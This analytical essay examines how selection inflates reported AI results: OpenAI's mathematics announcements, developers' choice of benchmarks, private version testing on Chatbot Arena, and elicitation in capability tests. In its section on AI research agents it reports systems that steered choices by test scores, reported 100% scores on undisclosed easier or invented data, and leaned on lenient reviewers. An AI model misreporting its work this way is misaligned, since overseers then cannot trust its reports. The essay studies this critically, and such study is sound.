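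OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the problems and published its answers on February 14, 2026, just after the official solutions came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more, with several proofs still under review. OpenAI had dropped problem 2 from the count after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

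OpenAI published its answers to all ten problems, so readers knew how many it had tried. It also said more about its methods than companies usually do. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they made a few attempts and a person chose the best one. OpenAI called the project a fast sprint and conceded that it was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

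The score of five out of ten therefore counts problems solved with repeated attempts, some guidance and an expert judge. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a good proof among them. OpenAI's staff and advisers were well qualified to do this, but they were still wrong about problem 2.

The model was also still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that it solved problems 9 and 10 at first and, staff believed, at least three more as training went on. He said problem 6 came next, and problem 4 two days after that. Lee found it "pretty incredible to watch a model get tangibly smarter day by day." The model may well have been improving, but each new version, like each rewritten prompt, also gave staff another try at the problems that had failed before, so the total could have risen even without any improvement.

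For the same reason, the gap between the organisers' two correct answers and OpenAI's five does not measure the difference between public models and OpenAI's internal one. The internal model was probably better, but it also had more attempts, help from experts and a week of further training.

Scientific American reported that the rules disallowed human mathematical input, and quoted Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asking how anyone could tell the human part from the AI part once people were involved. A transcript would have helped with this, but according to The Stack, OpenAI's researchers had not kept clear records of their input. They later developed a method that they said would give similar results without human help, but had tested it on only one proof. OpenAI added an appendix to its submission containing prompts meant to simulate what the staff had typed.

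OpenAI's submission looks like sincere selection by people who were excited about a model and in a hurry. Staging doesn't fit, since nearly everything critics held against the submission came from OpenAI's own account. The team disclosed the kinds of help they remembered giving, but without a log they could not say how much help went into each proof. The organisers ran First Proof's second batch under controlled conditions.

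### Ten results and $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, in areas from sphere packing to cryptography. It released a version of each proof that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, noted that one of them was the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit on how tightly balls can fit together in high-dimensional space. Another settled the long-standing question of whether non-sofic groups exist. (A sofic group is one that simpler, finite objects can approximate in a certain way.)

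News reports repeated a price of $2,000, but writers disagreed about what it covered. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it as the maximum cost of each result. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* took it as the cost of all ten results. The wording in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* supports the second reading. It gives roughly $2,000 as the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", or about $200 a result.

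OpenAI calculated that figure at the rates it charged for Sol, a model already on sale, because Astra had no public price yet. The figure covers only finding the solutions, not writing the manuscripts, which people did with the model, or formalising the proofs, which the model did later. It also leaves out problems on which the model found nothing. OpenAI described the ten as "a selection" without saying how many problems it had tried, an omission Willison noticed the same day.

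The failures could easily have cost more than the successes. Suppose Astra solved one problem in twenty, and each attempt used $200 of tokens, whether or not it succeeded. OpenAI would have spent $40,000 to try 200 problems and solve ten, or $4,000 per success. That would still be cheap for results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. But a university department that set aside $200 for one open problem would have only a 5% chance of getting a solution.

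OpenAI also understated what people had contributed before the model began. Its announcement originally claimed that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. The key step in the proof about non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI later changed the announcement's wording.

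Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately disregarding earlier work. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give proper credit in the paper, and blamed the damage on publicity meant to sound impressive. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

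Fournier-Facio's explanation of the announcement seems more likely, because the announcement's claim about a decade without progress was easy to disprove. That claim also resembles the mistake of October 2025. In both cases, OpenAI staff didn't know of earlier work and took that as a sign that there was none. Neither mistake affects whether the new theorems are true. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument about non-sofic groups "creative and at the same time elementary".

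### Tao's account of the missing information

Later in August, Tao (2026) explained why debates about such results keep repeating, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay developed from a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao writes the claim that AI can do mathematics as a template with blanks: in the near future, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, manage some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. People who fill in the blanks differently can disagree completely about "AI capability" while accepting the same facts.

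A published proof shows the task and the field, and experts can judge its quality. It doesn't show the success rate, the expense or the amount of supervision. Tao argues that most public evidence has these gaps because nobody gathered it under controlled conditions. Reporting bias is severe because "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers also often don't disclose the number of attempts, the human scaffolding, the computing power used, or how much of the answer was already in the literature.

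OpenAI's announcements from the previous year illustrate each item on that list. The First Proof submission was vague about the number of attempts and the amount of human help, the August price excluded the failures, and existing papers were overlooked in both the October 2025 post and the August announcement. Tao doesn't estimate how much the bias inflates any particular claim, and says the essay is not about capabilities. It is useful here as a description of what is missing, written by someone who has followed and publicly discussed many of these results.

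Tao adds that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be true. Sceptics can do this too. When the number of failures is not disclosed, a developer who hopes for success may assume there were few, a mathematician who dreads it may assume there were many, and neither can correct the other.

A developer who shows only the successful run also withholds part of what mathematicians and others could have learned from the work. Tao argues that authors help their colleagues absorb a proof by describing the false starts and insights along the way, while current AI tools reveal little about how they reached a solution.

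### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had given the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company put the number at about 4,000 and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups.

Many of the results are correct and important. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, judge that at least three are at the level of a Fields Medal. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. Lean has verified the proof, and Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician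 at Rutgers, wrote that it would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do many new things with them.

This release would be impressive under any plausible amount of selection, but the number of problems attempted still matters for predicting how the model would do on the next one.

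Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9.3%. It is rough partly because the families differ in how much they achieve. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. At the time of their article, 42% had a complete proof in Lean. The success rate depends heavily on which of these a reader counts.

| What counts as a success | Families | Share of 4,000 problems |
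|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row gives a minimum, since OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. Most of the remaining results may well be right, but Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

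Families and problems are also different units. Fortnow lists "The Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger conjectures" as a single family among the computer science results, so one family can settle more than one conjecture. If OpenAI counted those conjectures as separate problems among the 4,000, the number of problems solved is higher than 372. Some results also depend on others. A paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release, and four papers cite the one on the zeta function. The 372 successes are therefore not independent draws from the 4,000 problems.

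The ratio also leaves out how many attempts each problem received. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This describes the runs that worked, and it would still be true if OpenAI had sent the same prompt several times and kept the best answer. If all the problems were equally hard and the attempts were independent, solving 9.3% of the problems would imply a 9.3% chance of success per attempt with one attempt at each problem, about 2.4% with four, and about 1% with ten.

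Some problems also got special treatment. OpenAI said that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result took far more computing power. Counting it among the successes of a uniform, low-compute method makes that method look stronger than it was.

The success rate also depends on which 4,000 problems were chosen, so no single number is the rate at which the model solves open problems. A list of famous conjectures would give the same model a lower rate than a list of technical questions that no one had seriously attempted. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Different problems or a different rule for what counts as solved could account for much of the gap between that figure and 9.3%.

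The figure of 4,000 problems implies that the model produced nothing OpenAI chose to publish on roughly nine out of ten, so Marcus (2026) overstated the problem when he complained the next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, that "we know nothing about the failure rate". He has a better case about the procedure, because outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go before Lean checked it or revised its work repeatedly in response to errors. The two procedures would have very different implications for fields that have no automatic checker.

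### The cost and the human share

Knowing how many problems OpenAI tried makes it possible to include failed attempts in the cost of each published result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI tried nearly eleven problems for each family it published. If the failures used as much computing power as the successes, each published result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. The figure could be lower if the model stopped early on problems it couldn't solve, or higher if it worked on them until it ran out of time.

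These averages don't apply to every result the company has announced. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) contrasts the October release with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing power. Someone who remembers that famous proof but associates it with the October prices will badly underestimate the cost of solving a famous problem.

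OpenAI's account suggests that people did much less during the October runs than for First Proof. If most results came from one prompt and one agent, no one suggested strategies along the way or asked the model to repair weak passages. That is an important change in eight months, and it makes the October release better evidence of what a model can do alone. People still chose the problems, decided which outputs to publish and built whatever system ran the agent.

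It is harder to judge how much the prompts contributed. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with short summaries of what it called the model's reasoning on those ten problems. The summaries are not a full record of what the model tried. A prompt can contain only a conjecture, or it can also include the theorem to start from and the likely answer. For the other 362 families, readers cannot see which kind of prompt the model received.

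## How does selection enter papers, benchmark tables and leaderboards?

A benchmark score averages a model's results over many tasks, so a single lucky output can't produce a high score. But people still choose which scores to publish. A research paper covers some of the experiments its authors ran, and a launch announcement covers some of the benchmarks the developer tried. A developer may submit dozens of versions of a model to a public leaderboard that ranks only one of them.

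### Choices behind a published comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to show that her new method of training models beats an older one. Training involves chance, so she trains her model with several random seeds and reports the best score. She also tries several temperatures, and perhaps more than one harness, and keeps what works best. Epoch AI warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that choices at every stage of running a benchmark can change the result, which makes scores hard to compare. Each time she keeps the highest of several noisy scores, the winner's curse pushes her published score further above the true one.

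A researcher usually gives the older method less attention than her own. Suppose the two methods are equally good, the settings make no real difference, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If she reports the best of 20 settings for her own method and a single run of the older one, hers will come out ahead by 2.8 points on average. Using the best of five settings for the older method would cut the expected lead to about 1.1 points, and the lead would vanish only if she tried the same number of settings for both.

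Tuning a rival method too little is probably the easiest of these mistakes to make by accident. A researcher who has spent months on her own method knows which prompts and settings suit it, but she takes the rival's settings from an old paper. She can make this mistake without discarding any results. She can also pick an easy benchmark by accident, since people tend to test a method on the problems they had in mind when they built it.

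Picking the best seed or harness by accident is harder, because someone who reports one of twenty seeds knows about the other nineteen. She may still be sincere if she blames the low scores on failed training runs or bugs.

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than any setting. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning on any of ten benchmarks. Either model has an 83% chance of winning on at least four, which would let its developer publish a table of four correct results that all show it ahead. A model with only a 30% chance of winning on each benchmark would still allow such a table 35% of the time.

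Negative results often go unreported because teams have little reason to write them up. As with the attempts on Erdős problems, a reader may see one team's honest success and none of the other teams' failures.

### Which benchmarks developers highlight

Developers now announce most new models in blog posts and press releases, where no reviewer asks about missing results. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks named in 139 release announcements from 2025. The announcements came from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

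Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5%. A buyer comparing two new models from their announcements may therefore find few benchmarks with scores for both.

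Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures how well models write code, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under reasoning or agentic skills, and xAI changed the benchmark's label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer who wants to show progress in reasoning can cite a coding score as evidence.

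Some developers write the tests as well. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own models, and 19 of these date from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks of its own. A company may have good reasons for this, such as measuring something existing tests miss. But its staff decide what the test covers while also deciding what the model should be good at, so even a test written in good faith is likely to suit the model.

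Criticism of a benchmark seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had answers that conflicted with published evidence. More than 60% of the announcements that highlighted the exam came out after that report.

These figures don't show that developers hid bad scores. A company that sells a video model needs different tests from one that sells a coding agent, and companies drop old benchmarks once every model does well on them. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards and technical papers, where developers often report more results. A developer that ran a benchmark, did badly and left out the score would be better evidence of selection, but researchers can't detect that from announcements.

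*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no developer-published scores for two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions. The public record doesn't show whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and withheld the results. Chan's question about the benchmarks missing from the GPT-4o announcement remains open for the same reason.

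### The 27 versions before Llama 4

A public leaderboard seems to solve this problem, since an outside organisation runs the test and publishes the scores. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena converts these votes, which it calls battles, into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from whom it beat and how often. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by d points on the Arena's scale should win this share of their battles:

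1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 50 points corresponds to winning 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 points to 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the Arena in early 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves, to trace unnamed models to their developers. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images.

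The Arena told developers their private versions' scores but published scores only for versions they released. A developer could test many versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the others unreported. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they don't know how Meta chose among its 27 versions or how much it gained.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had started the study after noticing that the Arena showed Cohere's model to users less often than rival models.

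They estimated the possible gain with a simulation, in which a developer draws versions of a model from a family whose average score is 1,200 and keeps the best. With 20 versions, the winner scored about 50 points above the average. (A summary box in the paper still gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, which is inconsistent with the main text.)

Then they tried it on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena that the two were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

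### How much did private testing help?

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated figure depended on how much the researchers had let scores vary between versions, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a developer who tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as people cast new votes after the release. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were consistent with each other.

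| Case | Gap or gain in points | Share of battles it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's estimate for the best of 50 versions | 11 | 51.6% |
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 17 | 52.4% |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 38 | 55.4% |
| Simulated best of 20 versions | 50 | 57.1% |

Arena is right about the simulation. The best of 20 draws lies 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 50 points means the simulated scores had a standard deviation of about 27. The confidence intervals for the Aya-Vision-8B copies were roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 20 identical versions would gain only about 20 points. The rest of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

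Arena's lower figure seems to include only what a developer would gain by chance if its versions were identical. After 3,000 votes in fairly even battles, chance moves a score by a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 14, close to Arena's 11. Singh and colleagues were therefore largely measuring something else, which was how far a developer could raise its score by choosing among versions that differ.

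The criticism about identical copies stands despite the overlapping intervals, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from chance differences, and a gap of 17 points is about what chance would produce. The gap reflects a small difference in votes, but it can make a larger difference in rank because many models have nearly the same score.

The 38-point gap between the larger models is probably too big to be due to luck alone. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and the Arena may have done that here. If the developer releases the winning version, users get whatever real advantage it has. But the advantage may be specific to the Arena, where people vote after reading two answers and may prefer the friendlier or longer one.

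A leaderboard can rank a different version of a model from the one released to the public. The Arena first ranked an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, while people could download only a different version. Fresh votes could not have corrected this mismatch, because they would have gone to the customised model. Willison (2025) quoted the Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. The Arena then released more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

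Private testing also gives developers more prompts from the public, because each version collects its own. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, and raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to a live vote. The experiment does show that a model can improve a great deal at Arena-style questions, though Singh and colleagues saw little benefit on other tasks.

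Part of the dispute was about definitions. Arena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard's data, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper separately counts models whose weights anyone can download, and adding them brings its total to 38.6%.

### What the Arena's rules say now

Arena said that any developer could test private versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts can be true if the policy was public but few people noticed it.

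The organisation, then called LMArena, changed its rules within a month. From May 27, 2025, it marked a score as "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted after the release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. That threshold was generous, because the best of ten versions gains about three-quarters as much from luck as the best of 27. LMArena also promised to list retired models and publish all the votes behind the public ranking.

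The newer rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* are stricter. They apply the label, now "preliminary", to any model that its developer tested anonymously and later released, until it has enough new votes. How much this helps depends on how the Arena treats the old votes. If it pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, 60% of the lucky gain will remain. A score based only on the new votes would include none of that gain.

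Developers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Under the current rules, readers can't see how many versions a developer tried or how the rejected ones scored.

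Willison thought the Arena's first reply missed this point. The Arena had tried to reassure people by saying that it published only the score of the model a developer released. But a developer can follow that rule and still have only its best score published, by releasing whichever version scored highest. The unpublished scores would also show how consistently a company builds good models.

The Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Developers who pay for evaluations have an interest in keeping poor results private, which gives the Arena a commercial reason not to publish every score. This doesn't show that payments affect the ranking.

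### When AI agents choose the results

AI agents can now run experiments and write papers, so the person who would have picked the best result may no longer be involved. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select results themselves. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. In it, a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

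Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model on a training set, compare alternatives on a validation set, and use a test set once at the end. If they instead choose between alternatives by their test scores, the winning score tends to be too high, as it does with tuned prompts.

Both systems generate several candidate experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues ranked sets of five candidates by their training and validation results. In the original sets, the test scores followed the same order. In the altered sets, the researchers reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the best validation result had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both cases. Each system made 200 choices under each condition.

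| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst validation result unless that candidate had the best test score, in which case it chose it about half the time. Agent Laboratory shifted less but in the same direction. Neither system needed a sincere belief in its method to do this. Each system's designers had given the scoring step access to the test results, which made candidates with high test scores look successful.

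The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates the results in an ordinary paper written by these systems. Validation and test scores usually agree fairly well, but Luo and colleagues reversed them by hand to see which one the systems followed. They also tested only two systems, both from 2025.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues found a less expected kind of selection, in the choice of data. They secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so even a program that had found the hidden rule should score only about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% three times and 97.5% once. It had not looked at the test answers in these runs, but had used a subset of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

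The systems also chose benchmarks badly. Luo and colleagues asked them to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 was given no earlier scores, it picked from the easiest group 18% of the time, about what chance would give. When it was given the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, it did so 47.1% of the time. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, which is careless but doesn't favour a good result.

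These problems are hard to spot in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find the flawed projects in a set that included some they had altered to contain a flaw. It was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the code and the logs of every experiment. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so it could help a human reviewer decide where to look but could not replace one.

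### Agents that gave up their best claims

Companies have also cited peer-review acceptances as evidence that AI can do research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and announce only the acceptances. Reviewers' decisions also depend heavily on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

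Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked people who had worked on those papers to grade the results. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments.

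Both papers were clearly rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But when Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. The agent studying personalities had planned to show that traits carried over to behaviour it had not trained, but gave up that claim after an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and reported that the result overturned its new main claim as well.

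Abandoning a claim can also be a form of selection. The agents often rejected an idea after one small experiment that could easily have missed a real effect, then presented the failure as a finding. Some collaborators on the project thought settling on a negative result so early was close to gaming the task. A negative paper is easier to finish than a positive one because a weak experiment is more likely to find nothing.

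The agents were also uneven in what they checked and cited. The agent working on tables had a negative finding, and when a repeat experiment seemed to reverse it, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The correction was right, but people also look hardest for errors in results that contradict their conclusions. Both agents asked several AI tools to review their drafts, then gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer in their final reports. David Africa, who graded the paper on personalities, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

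Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. This makes it less likely that the failures came from a quirk of one model, but the sample is still only two research questions. The agents were also told that experts would grade their papers, which may have made their claims more cautious. They were more candid than the 2025 systems that Luo and colleagues studied, but the difference could come from the software as well as the models. The 2025 systems had a scoring step with access to test results when it compared finished experiments. Adding such a step to a newer agent could bring the bias back, however candid the underlying model is.

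## When is reporting the best attempt legitimate?

Mathematicians discard most of their ideas and publish the one that worked, and this isn't usually considered cherry-picking. AI developers can often defend reporting their best attempt in the same way. Whether the defence succeeds depends on what they claim and how they identified the best attempt.

### What one verified success proves

One genuine success is enough to establish an existence claim, so a proof found after a thousand tries is as good as one found on the first, and other people can build on either. The same goes for security flaws. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when Claude found cryptographic weaknesses, but people who rely on a cipher need to know about a weakness no matter how many searches found nothing.

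This defence works only if somebody can check the output. Lean suits this purpose well. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean* that only a small core of the program has to be trustworthy and that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. His example is a proof by Alexeev and Mixon, who used ChatGPT to write Lean code that resolved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize. A reader can accept the result without knowing how many drafts ChatGPT produced.

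But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system called AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. If the translation drops a condition, the checker may pass a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Repeated attempts make this more likely. Suppose the real problem is beyond the model, but one translation in 200 makes it trivial. After 500 attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one has produced a "verified" proof. A mathematician can usually catch this mistake by reading the formal statement, which tends to be much shorter than the proof.

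Software tests are weaker checks than Lean. *Large Language Monkeys* found that for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the same solution could pass the tests on one run and fail them on another. A developer who keeps trying may eventually pass such a test by luck. Luck doesn't explain the paper's main result, though, because leaving out those problems changed it little.

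### Could a user have picked the same output?

People who watch a demonstration usually expect to get similar results themselves, and whether they can depends on how the developer picked the best attempt. If software picked it and customers get that software too, the selection is part of the system. But customers don't get the selection step if the developer picked the attempt herself because she already knew the answer.

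Suppose a model proves a lemma in Lean on 3% of its attempts. A developer's harness makes up to 100 attempts, checks each proof in Lean, and returns the first one that passes. The developer has a 95% chance of getting a proof, and so does a customer who runs the same harness on a lemma of the same difficulty. The developer can fairly advertise the 95% figure, provided she also says that it takes up to 100 attempts.

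The second task is to date an unsigned letter. The developer knows the date because the postmarked envelope survives in another archive, and she reads the model's 100 answers until she finds one that matches. She again has a 95% chance of finding a correct answer to show. A historian with an undated letter would get many conflicting dates and have no envelope to check them against. If he picked one at random, he would be right 3% of the time.

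*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured this difference with a small language model that attempted each grade-school math question 32 times. The researchers compared several ways of choosing among the attempts.

| Way of choosing one of 32 answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Checker that is always right | 77.2% |
| Checker that gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time | 53.1% |
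| Most common answer | 45.5% |
| Checker that gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time | 28.7% |
| Checker that looks only at the answer's format | 21.3% |
| No choice (a single attempt) | 20.9% |

A student without the answer key could more than double the model's score by taking its most common answer, but only someone with the key could reach 77.2%. The format checker did hardly better than no selection at all, which is a reason to be wary of picking outputs because they look right.

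The gap can grow much larger with more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 harder mathematics problems, and at least one attempt was correct on 98.44% of them. The best method for selecting an answer without the answer key was correct on only 41.41%. It had already reached 40.50% with 100 attempts, so the other 9,900 helped very little if you didn't know the answers. The model is old, but the difficulty remains wherever correct answers are rare and nothing distinguishes them from wrong ones.

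Between a perfect checker and none at all, what matters most is how often the checker accepts wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a system with an imperfect checker does almost as well as one with a perfect checker when it makes few attempts, but hits a ceiling when it makes many. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the harness returns the first answer that the checker accepts, its success rate can never exceed

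τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

For the model that is right 3% of the time, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones limits the accuracy of accepted answers to 76%, however many attempts the model makes. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the limit is 24%.

Tests help a user choose among attempts only if she has them before she has the answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, five attempts by a cheap DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the software faults, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% and cost almost five times as much. The faults come from SWE-bench, which takes its tests from the code changes that fixed them. A programmer with a new fault doesn't have such tests, so to benefit from the cheap model's five attempts, she would have to write her own tests or read all five.

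The same issue affects current benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the software told the models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. They consider such feedback most realistic where users can check answers themselves, for example with a proof checker or by running code. It is less realistic for open-ended expert questions, where the answer may not be known yet.

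Even the 9.3 points depend on generous scoring, which counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. A user without the answer key would probably take the first submission or the last. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only one of those two, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the models kept their correct answers, so the stricter scoring made no difference.

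### Tests for dangerous abilities

Someone testing whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks needs to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of it, not the average result of casual attempts. The main mistake to avoid is underestimating the model through weak elicitation, which means making too little effort to get its best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls avoiding such underestimates a key priority, and cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

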